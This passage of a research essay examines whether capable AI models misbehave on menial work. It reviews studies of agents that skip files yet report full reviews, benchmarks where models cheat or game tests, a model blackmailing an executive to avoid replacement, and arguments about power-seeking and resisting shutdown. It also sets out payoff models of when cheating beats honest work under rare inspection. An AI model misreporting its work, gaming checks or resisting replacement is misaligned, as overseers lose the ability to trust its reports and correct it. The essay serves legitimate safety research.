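Both experiments keep the task the same and change only what completing it brings about, so any difference in quality must come from the outcome. But an overqualified clerk usually objects to the work itself, and a bonus doesn't make invoices interesting. A clerk who does nothing extra for a bonus might still take more care over work she enjoys. Likewise, a model could do no better work when the result would save a thousand lives, and still write tracking replies less carefully than poems.

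Researchers studying this question have to compare different tasks, which are rarely equally hard. Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Motivation in Large Language Models*. They asked five models to rate from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do each of about 1,300 tasks, and had a language model grade the results. Reported motivation correlated with overall performance at 0.33 when the models gave the rating before starting, and at 0.41 when they gave it afterwards. The models also tended to choose the tasks they had rated higher. The five models, which include GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, date from 2024, so the results may not hold for current models.

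The correlation is higher when the model rates its motivation after the task, but this is weaker evidence because the model then has its own answer in its context and may report low motivation because the answer is poor. A rating given before the task avoids this problem, but it may partly be a prediction of how well the model will do. Some of the tasks were impossible for any chatbot, such as physical actions, and one asked the model to count from one to a billion. A model would naturally rate these low and then do them badly.

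Nahum and colleagues' analysis makes this explanation plausible. They also asked the models about separate aspects of motivation, and the answers fell into two groups, which the researchers call "want" and "able". The "able" group covers mastery and lack of fear, and it had a correlation of 0.80 with overall motivation. If it also had a correlation of 0.41 with performance (an invented figure), the product of the two would be 0.33. A sense of being able to do the task could then produce the whole of the earlier correlation, with no contribution from wanting to do it.

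The team also tried to change the model's motivation directly by adding a sentence or two before the task. In one version, they described the task as meaningless. In another, they told the model that the task was probably too difficult for it and that "there is no point in trying hard". Both versions reduced graded effort, overall performance and answer length. Because the task stayed the same, its difficulty can't explain the drop.

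Obedience can explain the effect of the discouraging messages, though. A user who writes that there is no point in trying hard has more or less asked for a short answer, and one who calls a task meaningless has hinted at it. The results from the encouraging messages also fit this explanation. Those messages raised models' reported motivation, but their effects on performance were mixed and differed from model to model. If motivation governed effort, raising it should have improved performance more reliably. A better test would tell the model that nobody will ever read its report but instruct it to check every line, so that obedience alone couldn't explain any skipped lines.

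If the parcel company's standing instructions describe the job as trivial, the model may give worse answers. It may not matter much to the company whether the model is demoralised in some functional sense or merely compliant.

### Skipping part of a long job

Newer models cut corners on assigned work even when nobody has hinted that they should. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review sets of files, such as a software team's list of outstanding work or a collection of mathematical proofs. The jobs were long but feasible, and each set fit in the model's context. The researchers counted a file as opened if the agent saw even one line found only in that file. In 67.9 per cent of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 80.4 per cent of those incomplete runs, its final report claimed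 a full review or did not mention the unopened files.

Agents that falsely claimed to have completed the review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file.

Smyth and colleagues didn't measure what the models preferred, so their results don't show whether dislike contributed to the skipping. An agent may skip files because its training rewarded reports that looked complete, or because it searched for the files that seemed important and stopped there. A comparison of the three Claude models is mild evidence against dislike. Complete coverage rose from 25 per cent of runs for Sonnet 5 to 39 per cent for Opus 5 and 47 per cent for Fable 5, the most capable. Tedium aversion tends to be stronger in more capable models, so if it caused the skipping, we would expect coverage to fall as capability rose.

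The aversion gap that Wang and colleagues measured, Δ, could be used to test directly whether dislike reduces effort. Each model would review 40 nearly identical invoices and 40 varied letters, matched for length and for how hard the errors are to find. If dislike reduces effort, the models with the largest Δ should skip the most invoices relative to letters. Models sometimes do less than a task requires, and discouraging messages or harmful causes can lower the quality of their work, but no experiment has yet shown that they do a task worse because they would rather be doing another.

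### From disliking work to breaking rules

Reward hacking seems at first to offer better evidence. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents took planted opportunities to cheat in ten kinds of work. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cheated in 100 per cent of episodes of menial computation, such as finding the two prime factors of a large number without writing code, and in 35 per cent of creative writing episodes. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 43 per cent of the menial computation episodes and 5 per cent of the creative writing ones.

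This is consistent with models cheating on work they find tedious, but the two kinds of work differ in other ways. Factoring a large number without code is hard as well as dull, and the model can cheat by running code, which has no equivalent in the writing task. Tedium also doesn't explain the results for mathematical research. Fable 5.1 cheated in 92 per cent of the episodes that asked it to prove open conjectures, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 62 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for menial computation. Proving an open conjecture is hard but not menial, so difficulty explains the pattern in these two models better than tedium does.

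Studies of models' internal activity connect something like an emotion to cheating. In Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), researchers altered the activity patterns for emotion words in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Strengthening the patterns for pleasant emotions while the model read about an activity made it more likely to prefer that activity. Strengthening the pattern for "desperate" made it cheat more often on coding tasks that had no honest solution. So states of this kind can affect both which tasks a model prefers and how it does them, as the analogy with workers requires. But the state that led to cheating was desperation, which rose as the model failed repeatedly, and nobody showed that dull work causes it.

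In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) isolated a similar state more directly. They had models write stories in which everyday tasks, such as tuning a piano or laying a floor, went well or badly, and extracted the difference in the models' internal activity between the two kinds of story. None of the stories involved cheating. In the model Qwen3.6-27B, this "going badly" pattern tended to strengthen before the model cheated on an impossible coding task and weaken afterwards. When the researchers subtracted some of the pattern, cheating on one such task fell from 97 to 39 per cent. Adding it on another raised cheating from 41 to 87 per cent.

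These changes were about ten times as large as the natural rise before a cheat, so the natural rise probably explains only part of the behaviour. The pattern also varied between models, and in GPT-OSS-20B it was as strong in runs that failed without cheating as in runs that cheated.

If this pressure comes from repeated failure, extra capability should usually reduce it, because a model that can do far more than its task needs will rarely fail twenty times in a row.

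Even easy work can go badly if someone keeps rejecting it. In *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026) only told Gemma 3 27B that its answers were wrong. Several indicators of frustration rose, and the model became 38 percentage points more likely to read an answer key. The researchers call their results preliminary, but this is the closest experiment to ordinary use because they did not artificially change the model's internal activity. A customer who repeatedly insists that a correct delivery date is wrong might have a similar effect on the parcel model, but would be just as likely to have it on a weaker model whose ability exactly matched the job.

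There is even less evidence about overreach and sabotage. Slama and colleagues scored their agents on whether they solved the task, so an agent that solved it by opening files without permission would have counted as a success. The poor work that Zhou and Ackerman's models did for harmful causes comes closest to sabotage, but a poor essay doesn't show that the model was trying to make the cause fail.

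## Whether models imitate resentful employees

A model could do a dull job badly without disliking it, by continuing the kind of story its situation resembles. Its training text includes many accounts of gifted people stuck in bad jobs, many of whom sulk, slack off or get even with the boss. According to the imitation hypothesis, a model that misbehaves in such a job is imitating one of these characters. The model doesn't have to be bored, feel wronged or have a career to lose, so most of the differences between a clerk and a deployed model don't count against the hypothesis.

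### How the imitation would work

A developer first trains a model to predict text, much of which is about people. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, compare the model at this stage to an author who has to work out what each character wants. In a continuation they quote, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself, and the model has him write a lukewarm reference. A model that can write a character like David can also write an overqualified employee, such as a physicist who stamps parking permits and has stopped caring about doing it well.

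The text so far makes some characters more likely than others. If R is a resentful employee, H is a helpful one and x is the text so far, then

P(R | x) / P(H | x) = [P(R) / P(H)] × [P(x | R) / P(x | H)]

The first ratio on the right is how common resentful employees are compared with helpful ones before the model reads anything. The second is how much better the text fits a resentful employee than a helpful one. For an invented example, suppose the starting odds are 1 to 10, and each unexplained rejection of good work is twice as likely in a resentful employee's story as in a helpful one's. After five rejections the odds are 32 to 10, so the resentful employee has a 76 per cent chance if these are the only two candidates.

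The model then writes what that character would do, and its own words become part of x. Very little text can be enough to call up a stock character. Marks and colleagues describe starting Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with an unfinished sentence about not revealing its secret goal. The model filled in the goal as making paperclips, the standard aim of a rogue AI in stories, and then gave the user an ordinary, harmless answer. The researchers think its training is extremely unlikely to have encouraged that goal.

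A model imitates what people write about work, which differs from how workers behave. Someone who is far overqualified for stacking shelves but likes the job has little reason to post about it. A model could therefore portray overqualified workers as worse than they are. But not every bitter character misbehaves. Marvin, the robot in Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, complains that he has a brain the size of a planet and has to escort visitors to the bridge, but he escorts them anyway. A model that imitated Marvin would complain and still do its job.

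### How assistant training works against it

After a model has learned to predict text, its developer trains it to respond as a helpful assistant, which makes the resentful employee a much less likely character. If the starting odds above fall from 1 in 10 to 1 in 10,000, five rejections raise them only to 32 in 10,000, or about 0.3 per cent. It would take fourteen rejections to make the character more likely than not. The calculation assumes that each rejection counts as fresh evidence, which is doubtful, since a tenth rejection adds little to the previous nine.

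There is good evidence that training can shift which character a model plays. In research that Marks and colleagues summarise, developers trained a model to put security flaws in code, and it began to express a wish to harm people. This didn't happen when the training prompts openly asked for insecure code. Inserting flaws on request is just following instructions, so it doesn't suggest a malicious character the way inserting them secretly does. However, Marks and colleagues doubt that later training only chooses among existing characters, because it also creates some new internal features.

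The assistant character isn't fixed, either. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Lu, Gallagher and colleagues identified a direction in models' internal activity that tracks how closely a model keeps to its assistant persona. They call a model's position along it "somewhat fragile", because certain prompts can push the model away from the persona and some natural conversations make it drift. Marks and colleagues give emotional conversations as an example. A customer who spent an hour asking the model how it felt about its job would be more likely to cause drift than one asking where a parcel is.

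Marks and colleagues discuss a case much like that of the overqualified employee. They suggest that if a model represents the assistant as humanlike, and the assistant seems to believe that people have forced it to do menial labour without its consent, the model may portray it as resentful or vengeful. In their experience, Claude Opus 4.6 hasn't expressed resentment towards Anthropic, though it has expressed discomfort with being a commercial product. They also warn that training a model to deny such feelings could backfire, because the model may then portray a character who is hiding them. A lack of complaints from such a model would therefore be weak evidence that it isn't portraying a resentful character.

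Claude's default character doesn't seem to hate clerical work. When Anthropic had Sonnet 4.5 choose between 64 activities, two at a time, formatting data into tables and spreadsheets was rated 1374, far below being trusted with something important (2465) but far above helping to defraud elderly people (583).

### Whether a persona affects choices

Playing a resentful character would matter more if it changed what a model does as well as its tone. Gilg and colleagues found an internal preference pattern in Gemma-3-27B that suggests a persona can do this. They paired 500 harmful tasks with harmless ones on the same topics and measured the pattern as the model carried them out. The harmless tasks scored 4.52 points higher when the model was in its usual persona, but the harmful ones scored 1.15 points higher when a prompt told it to be evil. A separate model that only encoded the text didn't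 show this reversal, so the wording of the conversation probably doesn't explain it.

Strengthening or weakening the same pattern also changed what the other personas chose. Averaged over six personas, the chance of choosing a given task went from about 5 to about 95 per cent. Even a prompt saying that the model adores cheese made it favour tasks about cheese.

This makes it plausible that a resentful persona would choose differently from a helpful one. But Gilg and colleagues told the model which persona to play, and a dull task contains no such instruction. Personas' representations of preferences also overlap only partly. In a larger model, Qwen-3.5-122B, a pattern learned from the usual assistant barely predicted the preferences of a version trained to be a sadist, and changing the pattern didn't control choices as it had in Gemma. The abstract for a conference version describes the preference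 representation as "largely shared across personas", while the fuller paper claims only that some preference information transfers.

Anthropic's research on emotions links stories to conduct more directly. The researchers used short stories about characters who felt each emotion to find the patterns that affected Claude's cheating. In one test, an early version of Sonnet 4.5 read emails revealing that a company was about to replace it and that an executive involved was having an affair. It blackmailed the executive 22 per cent of the time. IT Brief New Zealand reports that the pattern for "desperate" first appeared while the model read other characters' desperate emails, and later came to represent the model's own situation. Strengthening that pattern increased blackmail, and strengthening the one for "calm" reduced it. So emotion in the text a model reads can affect what it does, but a threat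 of replacement is a much stronger provocation than easy work.

### The overwork experiment

In the overwork experiment, described in Free Systems, Hall, Imas and Nguyen gave models a job much like the ones people complain about online. They told each agent that it was "Worker C" on a team of four and had it summarise a technical document according to a strict rubric. They varied four factors in the experiment.

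| Condition | Versions |
|---|---|
| Work | Accepted quickly with specific feedback, or sent back for five or six rounds with no explanation |
| Pay | Equal, or unequal because of performance, a coin flip or favouritism towards a human-operated system |
| Manager | Respectful, or curt and hierarchical |
| Stakes | Not mentioned, or a warning that low performers might be shut down and replaced |

The 3,680 sessions with the three models covered all 32 combinations, an average of 115 sessions each. Afterwards, each agent rated political statements from 1 to 7 and wrote tweets and opinion pieces about its experience.

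Agents whose work the manager kept rejecting expressed less belief in the legitimacy of the system. The shift was about 2 to 5 per cent of the scale, or roughly 0.1 to 0.3 points. The largest standardised effect was −0.6, for Sonnet 4.5, where

d = (average after repeated rejection − average after quick acceptance) / standard deviation

If the answers follow bell curves, a d of −0.6 means that a random Sonnet session with repeated rejection would express less faith in the system than one without it about two times in three. The change of opinion may still be slight, because d also depends on how much the answers vary. If Sonnet's average fell by 0.3 points, its answers had a standard deviation of only 0.5. In a group of people whose answers varied three times as much, the same fall would give a d of −0.2.

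An agent that lowers its rating of a system that keeps rejecting adequate work could be drawing a reasonable conclusion rather than playing a character. Imitation is a better explanation when the agent's views also shift on matters unrelated to the job. Sonnet also became more supportive of redistribution and trade unions, and responses to the statement that society needs radical restructuring changed more than responses to any other statement about legitimacy. "Unionize" was one of the words most characteristic of what agents wrote after the repetitive work. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro showed no noticeable change on redistribution or unions, so the evidence for a general change of character comes mainly from Sonnet.

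Pay and treatment had small effects, which is some evidence against the imitation hypothesis as well as relative deprivation, because rude bosses and unfair pay are standard in stories about resentful employees. The effects may have been small because the agents learned about pay in a single announcement after the task, whereas rejection took up five or six rounds of conversation. A fairer comparison would give each grievance the same amount of text.

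In a follow-up of 320 sessions, agents wrote notes for future instances of themselves. The notes rarely mentioned politics but almost always described the working conditions. New agents then read the notes and did the easier version of the job. On average, those that read notes from the repetitive job still expressed some of the earlier agents' disaffection. In one note, Gemini 3 Pro recalled the feeling of having no voice, warned of arbitrary rules, and advised the next worker to look for a way to appeal and, failing that, to "simply execute the task as given".

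The experiment measured only attitudes. Hall, Imas and Nguyen think disaffected agents may be more likely to shirk or sabotage tasks, and planned to study this. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) had agents make decisions in pairs and found that how they assigned responsibility was largely unrelated to how they compromised. But giving agents a simple persona did change how much risk they took.

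Some agents in the overwork experiment also wrote that they seemed to be in a study, and a model that recognises an experiment on working conditions may guess which answers would fit. A bigger problem for the question of overqualification is that all the agents had the same summarising job, so their surplus capability didn't depend on whether the manager accepted their work. The researchers varied rejection and repetition, and a model that found the job difficult might have reacted to these just as strongly.

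### Telling a model that it is overqualified

If imitation is the whole explanation, a cue that the model is overqualified should matter more than its actual surplus of ability, which the other accounts don't predict. For example, a weak model told that the parcel job wastes its talents could behave worse than a strong one told nothing. This is because, in the formula for the odds, only the text x can turn a helpful character into a resentful one, and x doesn't include the model's ability unless someone mentions it. Workers' beliefs about their surplus also seem to matter more than their measured surplus.

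Researchers could test this with two models from the same family that can both check delivery records easily, one much more capable than the other. Half of each model's runs would begin with a note from the operator saying that the model can do research-level mathematics and that this job uses almost none of its ability. For the weaker model, the note would be false. The other half would begin with an equally long note about the company's history. Every run would include an instruction to check every record, so that skipping some couldn't be explained as following a hint in the note. The researchers would count the records that the model skipped but claimed to have checked, and any use of a staff password left in the files.

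| Account | Weaker model, no cue | Weaker model, told it is wasted | Stronger model, no cue | Stronger model, told it is wasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Low | High | Low | High |
| Pressure from unused ability | Low | Low | High | High |
| Opportunity only | Low | Low | High if only this model can find the loopholes | Same as without the cue |

The most important comparison is between the weaker model with the cue and the stronger model without it. If they misbehaved in 15 and 10 per cent of runs respectively, the experiment would need about 700 runs of each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Testing both models with and without the cue would take about 2,800 runs in total, fewer than the overwork experiment used.

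The result might be less clear-cut than the table. A stronger model may play a resentful character more convincingly, or be more likely to treat the note as a test. It may also have learned in training that it is a frontier model, in which case it might not need the note to provide the cue.

Two additions to the experiment would help test whether models imitate resentful employees. The first would change the note to say that the model is far too capable for the job and chose it because it enjoys quiet, orderly work. The excess capability and the flattery would stay the same, but the character would be contented, so a model that imitates the character should behave well. The second would repeat the experiment on a base model, which has had no assistant training, and present the job as a story about an employee. If assistant training suppresses the resentful character, the cue should have a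 larger effect on the base model.

### An experiment that measured misconduct

Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Workerville*, came closer to testing how models act. They gave six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, 210 office tasks under 16 sets of working conditions. In one task, the agent had to report on job applicants without releasing their personal details, while a supplier pressed for the full table under a deadline. Other language models judged from the records whether the agent had disclosed protected information, carried out a harmful operation or deliberately done poor work.

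Under neutral conditions, agents did at least one of these in 26.7 per cent of runs. The researchers also gave some agents a long-term memory that encouraged caution and others one that included resentment, hostile suspicions and precedents for acting first. The rate of misconduct was 33.5 percentage points higher with the hostile memory than with the cautious one, and it was higher in all six models. Replacing a supportive supervisor with an adverse one raised the rate by 42.7 points.

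These effects are much larger than those the overwork experiment found on attitudes, but resentment may have had little to do with them. The adverse supervisor told agents to act before getting approval. In one example, the hostile memory recorded that earlier teams had acted first and dealt with approvals afterwards. An agent that followed those orders or copied the earlier teams would have misbehaved without imitating a resentful employee.

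In some of the results, the agents didn't behave like resentful employees. When Luo and colleagues gave agents with the hostile memory a supportive supervisor and cautious colleagues, misconduct rose by another 14.5 points, although good treatment should soften a grudge. More provocation didn't always lead to more misconduct, either. Agents disclosed protected information in 60.1 per cent of runs when two of the three influences (supervisor, colleagues and memory) were adverse, and in 50.3 per cent when all three were. Luo and colleagues conclude that similar behaviour in people and agents can come from very different processes.

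The same tasks could test imitation properly if no agent remembered both a reason for resentment and an example of rule-breaking. Some agents would remember only that the supervisor had insulted them, and others only that earlier teams had skipped approvals. A third group, which *Workerville* didn't include, would remember doing research-level work for months before being transferred to the applicant files.

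## How extra capability can lead to misbehaviour without any grievance

A model that neither resents its work nor imitates someone who does could still misbehave if a flawed score rewards misbehaviour and the model can exploit the flaw. Suppose again that the parcel company scores its system on complaints marked as resolved. A weak system can only look up parcels and explain delays, which resolves 60 per cent of complaints. A stronger one can also trace misrouted parcels and get depots to send them on, which resolves 80 per cent. But it can also write a short program that marks every complaint as resolved, which scores 100 per cent without helping any customers.

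If the strong system can carry out every plan that the weak one can, its best possible score is at least as high, but the results for customers may be worse. In this case, a system that always took the highest-scoring plan would serve customers better if it couldn't program.

### Goodhart's law

The complaints score is an example of Goodhart's law, usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Embedded Agency* (2019) traces the law to a 1975 remark by Charles Goodhart and describes four mechanisms behind it.

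In regressional Goodhart, the score is true quality plus some error, so choosing the highest score partly selects for error. A coach who drafts basketball players by height alone will get some tall people who can't play. In extremal Goodhart, a relationship that holds in ordinary cases fails in extreme ones. Longer answers may be better up to a page but worse at fifty pages. In causal Goodhart, the score and the goal share a cause, and raising the score directly doesn't advance the goal. If informative answers tend to be long, padding a poor answer won't make it informative. In adversarial Goodhart, the system manipulates the score, as the program that closes complaints does.

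The regressional kind is fairly mild. If quality and error both follow bell curves and are independent, an answer that scores x points above average has

expected quality above average = x × V / (V + W)

where V is the variance of quality and W the variance of the error. With equal variances, an answer that scores 4 points above average is on average only 2 points better. That is disappointing, but a higher score still means a better answer. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that this can change when the error sometimes takes extreme values. If enormous errors are common enough compared with enormous differences in quality, nearly all the top scores come from errors, and among those top scores a higher score goes with lower quality. A more capable system, which can search further, is more likely to reach them.

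### Early experiments and what has changed

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested whether stronger agents exploit flawed scores more. They built nine flawed scores across four simulated settings: traffic, a pandemic, blood glucose control and an Atari game. They made the agents more powerful, mainly by enlarging their neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000. With five of the nine scores, the agents did worse at the true goal as they grew, and in four of those five, their behaviour changed abruptly at a certain size.

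One agent controlled cars joining a motorway. It was meant to keep journeys short, but it was rewarded for the average speed of all the cars. Agents with small networks let the cars merge, which slowed the traffic slightly. Agents with large networks stopped the cars before they could join. The cars already on the motorway outnumbered the stopped ones and kept their speed, so the average rose while the people in the stopped cars stayed stuck. Extra capability didn't always do harm, though. In the Atari game Riverraid, Pan and colleagues rewarded agents for surviving with as little shooting as possible, although the true goal was to score points. Larger agents flew better, survived longer and scored more points.

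Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied language models. Developers often train these against a reward model, which is a second model that predicts how people would rate an answer. Gao and colleagues let one large reward model stand in for human judgement, trained smaller ones to imitate it, and then optimised language models against the small ones. When they generated many answers and kept the one that the small model rated highest, the large model's rating followed the curve

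R = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the selection has moved the answers from the language model's usual ones, and α and β depend on the reward model. The rating rises until d reaches α/2β. At twice that distance, the whole gain has gone.

The size of the language model made little difference to this. The rating peaked at almost the same distance with 6 billion parameters, or weights, as with 1.2 billion, and the gap between the two reward models' ratings was about the same. This counts against a simple rule that more capable models exploit their scores more. But Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes, and they warned that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately.

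Models have since become strong enough to game their evaluations. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) summarises reports from 2025 of reward hacking by OpenAI's o3 and similar behaviour in several other reasoning models. It now seems less clear than it did to Pan and colleagues that more capability makes the problem worse. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, under an improved reward, the rate of hacking fell from 25.5 per cent in a model with 2 billion parameters to 11.9 per cent in one with 32 billion, but that a reward based only on outcomes still failed at the largest size.

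*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) found a similar trend in programming. It gave agents visible tests for each feature of a program and kept back tests that combined the features. Nearly all the models did very well on the visible tests, but the stronger ones had a smaller drop on the hidden tests. The paper treats this drop as a measure of reward hacking, although an agent could also fail the hidden tests after honestly trying to build the whole program. In at least one case, an agent plainly cheated by producing a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs instead of writing a compiler.

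Phan and colleagues found that two earlier models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, discovered fewer of the planted chances to cheat than current models did, and took a smaller share of those they found. Greater ability alone could explain why the current models discovered more chances, but their greater tendency to take them suggests that training had also made them readier to cheat.

Making the reward model larger isn't a reliable remedy. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight reward models on pairs of answers, one good and one written to exploit the scoring. The models preferred the good answer between 68 and 84 per cent of the time, and one with 20 billion parameters did worse on most kinds of exploit than one with 3 billion. More human comparisons help, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) found that the improvement a reward model can support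 grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons it was trained on. By that rule, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the possible improvement by only about 41 per cent.

### When cheating pays

A simple model with invented numbers shows why extra capability can push in both directions. Let success at a task be worth 1. Honest work succeeds with probability h and costs effort e. Cheating succeeds with probability c and carries an expected penalty q, which combines the chance of being caught with the cost of it. A system that maximises its expected payoff will cheat when

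c − q > h − e

| Case | h | e | c | q | Honest work (h − e) | Cheating (c − q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task, system can cheat | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| Easy task, system can cheat | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| Hard task, system cannot cheat | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.25 | −0.20 |

The system that can cheat does so on the hard task but does the easy one honestly, though it could cheat equally well on either. The weak system does the hard task honestly only because it is unable to cheat.

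Capability raises both h and c, so the outcome depends on which rises first. The formula used in educational testing for the chance of success can illustrate this. Suppose honest work requires an ability of 4 and cheating requires an ability of 2, with e = 0.05 and q = 0.20.

| Ability | h | c | Honest work | Cheating | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.12 | −0.03 | −0.08 | Neither is worth trying |
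| 2 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.30 | Cheating |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.68 | Cheating |
| 6 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.78 | Honest work |

Cheating helps systems of middling ability most, because they can find the shortcut but can't do the job reliably. A system with an ability of 6 has a capability surplus of 2 and gains nothing by cheating. So a surplus can remove the reason to cheat, even though it also makes the system able to. One would predict the opposite from the Air Force recruits, who behaved worse in easier jobs.

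The protection isn't complete. When the surplus is very large, h and c are both close to 1, and the inequality reduces to q < e, so cheating is the better option if the effort it saves outweighs the expected penalty. Suppose the parcel model has to check a thousand records, which takes 0.10 in effort, and the company inspects so rarely that q is 0.03. Skipping the records and reporting them as checked is then worth 0.97, against 0.90 for doing the work, even though the model could check every record perfectly. A more capable system may also be better at hiding what it has done, which lowers q further. Boredom, if a model had it, would add to e, but even without boredom, cheating can be the better option when a job is long and has little supervision.

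### Scores with no ceiling

In the model above, success is worth 1 however the system achieves it, so cheating can't earn more than perfect honest work. Many real scores have no such limit. Suppose the parcel company rewards its system with one point for each complaint it resolves. If 100 customers complain this month, honest work can earn at most 100 points. A system that can create customer accounts could file 10,000 fake complaints and resolve them all.

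Being very good at the job no longer protects against cheating. If the system has a 99 per cent chance of resolving each real complaint, honest work has an expected score of 99 points. Tampering that yields 10,000 points has a higher expected score even if it works only 1 per cent of the time. If it works 90 per cent of the time, the expected penalty would have to exceed 8,900 points to deter it. Capping the score at 100 would restore the earlier result. Replacing the running total with a separate pass mark for each real complaint would too, as long as the system couldn't add complaints to the list.

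*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves a much stronger result for objectives that judge only outcomes. In one of its examples, a coding agent manages software for an electricity grid and is scored on the number of outages and on passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them and changes the simulator to keep passing the tests. An incompetent agent could never get these changes accepted, but a highly competent one could, creating a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout.

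The grid's operator could forbid both tricks once somebody noticed them. Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many others to list in advance. A safe score would need enough information to pick out a huge number of safe outcomes, because the agent may be unable to bring about any particular one. They estimate that describing a single outcome could take terabytes, and that a score might need to cover millions or billions of them. The proof assumes that knowing how good one outcome is reveals nothing about the others, except perhaps a group of very similar ones. People generalise more widely than that, and reward models may too, which could make a safe score much easier to specify than the theorem implies.

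The same paper proves "Goldilocks' Law", which holds that an agent with a flawed score can still do better than an agent that knows nothing if developers limit its capability by the right amount. The proof shows that a suitable limit and score exist, but it doesn't identify them for a particular job.

### Whether a small task limits the risk

An older argument holds that a capable system might seek power whatever its job. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain tendencies "unless explicitly counteracted". These tendencies include protecting themselves and acquiring resources, since a system that is switched off or short of resources usually achieves less. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some intermediate goals are useful for almost any final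 goal. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists his examples as self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources.

The argument applies, at least in part, even to a modest task. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". A robot whose only goal is to deliver one cup of coffee has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off on the way.

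The reason is weak, however, if the task is small. Suppose the parcel system has to give one customer a correct delivery date, and that taking over a spare server and blocking its own shutdown would raise its chance of success from 99 to 99.9 per cent. A system that aimed only to maximise that chance would do both for the extra 0.9 points. But an expected penalty worth more than 0.009 of a success would stop it, and once it had sent the date it would have no reason to keep running. With an open-ended score, each additional server and each additional month could bring more points, so a small penalty might not be enough. A job that looks small can be open-ended if the instruction is to keep customers as satisfied as possible for as long as possible.

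Several philosophers doubt that the argument predicts much even for larger goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examines the leading defences, including mathematical theorems about power-seeking, and concludes that none supports a version of the thesis strong enough to show that AI seriously threatens humanity's survival. *The Veto Variable* reports J. Dmitri Gallow's objection that randomly chosen desires would only bias an agent towards certain choices, and it concedes that an incentive of unknown size isn't a prediction. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, thinks the thesis has some truth but may be of limited use for prediction, because we often can't rank an agent's options by power without knowing what the agent wants. He thinks it is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power.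 A chatbot that can only read tracking records has virtually no chance of that.

### Systems that don't maximise

All these arguments become weaker if the system doesn't look for the best plan. One alternative is satisficing, which *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* (2018) defines as searching until an option exceeds a set level, then stopping. A satisficing parcel system that needs 95 points and finds an honest way to earn 99 would never look for the way to earn 10,000.

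Satisficing depends on which acceptable plan turns up first. If each plan the system considers has a probability A of passing honestly and B of passing by cheating, the chance that it settles on a cheat is

B / (A + B)

This is about 1 per cent in an easy job where A is 0.90 and B is 0.01, but 33 per cent in a hard job where A is 0.02 and B is still 0.01. A capability surplus therefore helps a satisficer too, because an honest plan is likely to come up early. But the rule doesn't make the satisficer prefer honest plans, and setting the bar too high makes it behave almost like a maximiser.

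*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) describes a related design that aims for a range of expected results, then uses safety criteria to choose among the ways of reaching it. A target of 95 to 105 points would rule out a plan certain to earn 10,000. But a gamble with a 1 per cent chance of 10,000 points and a 99 per cent chance of none has an expected score of 100, which is within the range, so the safety criteria would have to exclude it.

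*New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes another proposal, Jessica Taylor's quantilizer. She developed it for cases such as a system that is told to make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as human clerks' replies, ranks them by score and chooses at random from the top fraction f. No action becomes more than 1/f times as likely as it was in the original distribution. If one clerk in 10,000 cheats and f is 1 per cent, the system cheats at most 1 per cent of the time.

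That guarantee weakens as f shrinks. If the system chooses only from the top 1 in 10,000 replies and cheating always scores highest, it will cheat every time. Even at a rate of 1 per cent, it would cheat 10,000 out of a million customers. The method also offers little protection if cheating was common among the clerks. And it leaves some of the system's ability unused, because the system can only choose among things that clerks already do. That hardly matters for tracking parcels, where the best 1 per cent of clerks' replies are good enough, but it might be a serious loss when looking for a new drug.

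Gao and colleagues' method of keeping the best of n answers has a similar limit, because it can make any answer at most n times as likely as before. They raised n to as much as 60,000, where the limit gives very little protection.

### Habits in place of calculation

Training makes rewarded behaviour more common, so an AI system can develop a habit of cheating without comparing the payoffs c − q and h − e. Some evidence suggests that AI systems don't weigh the costs as the simple payoff model assumes.

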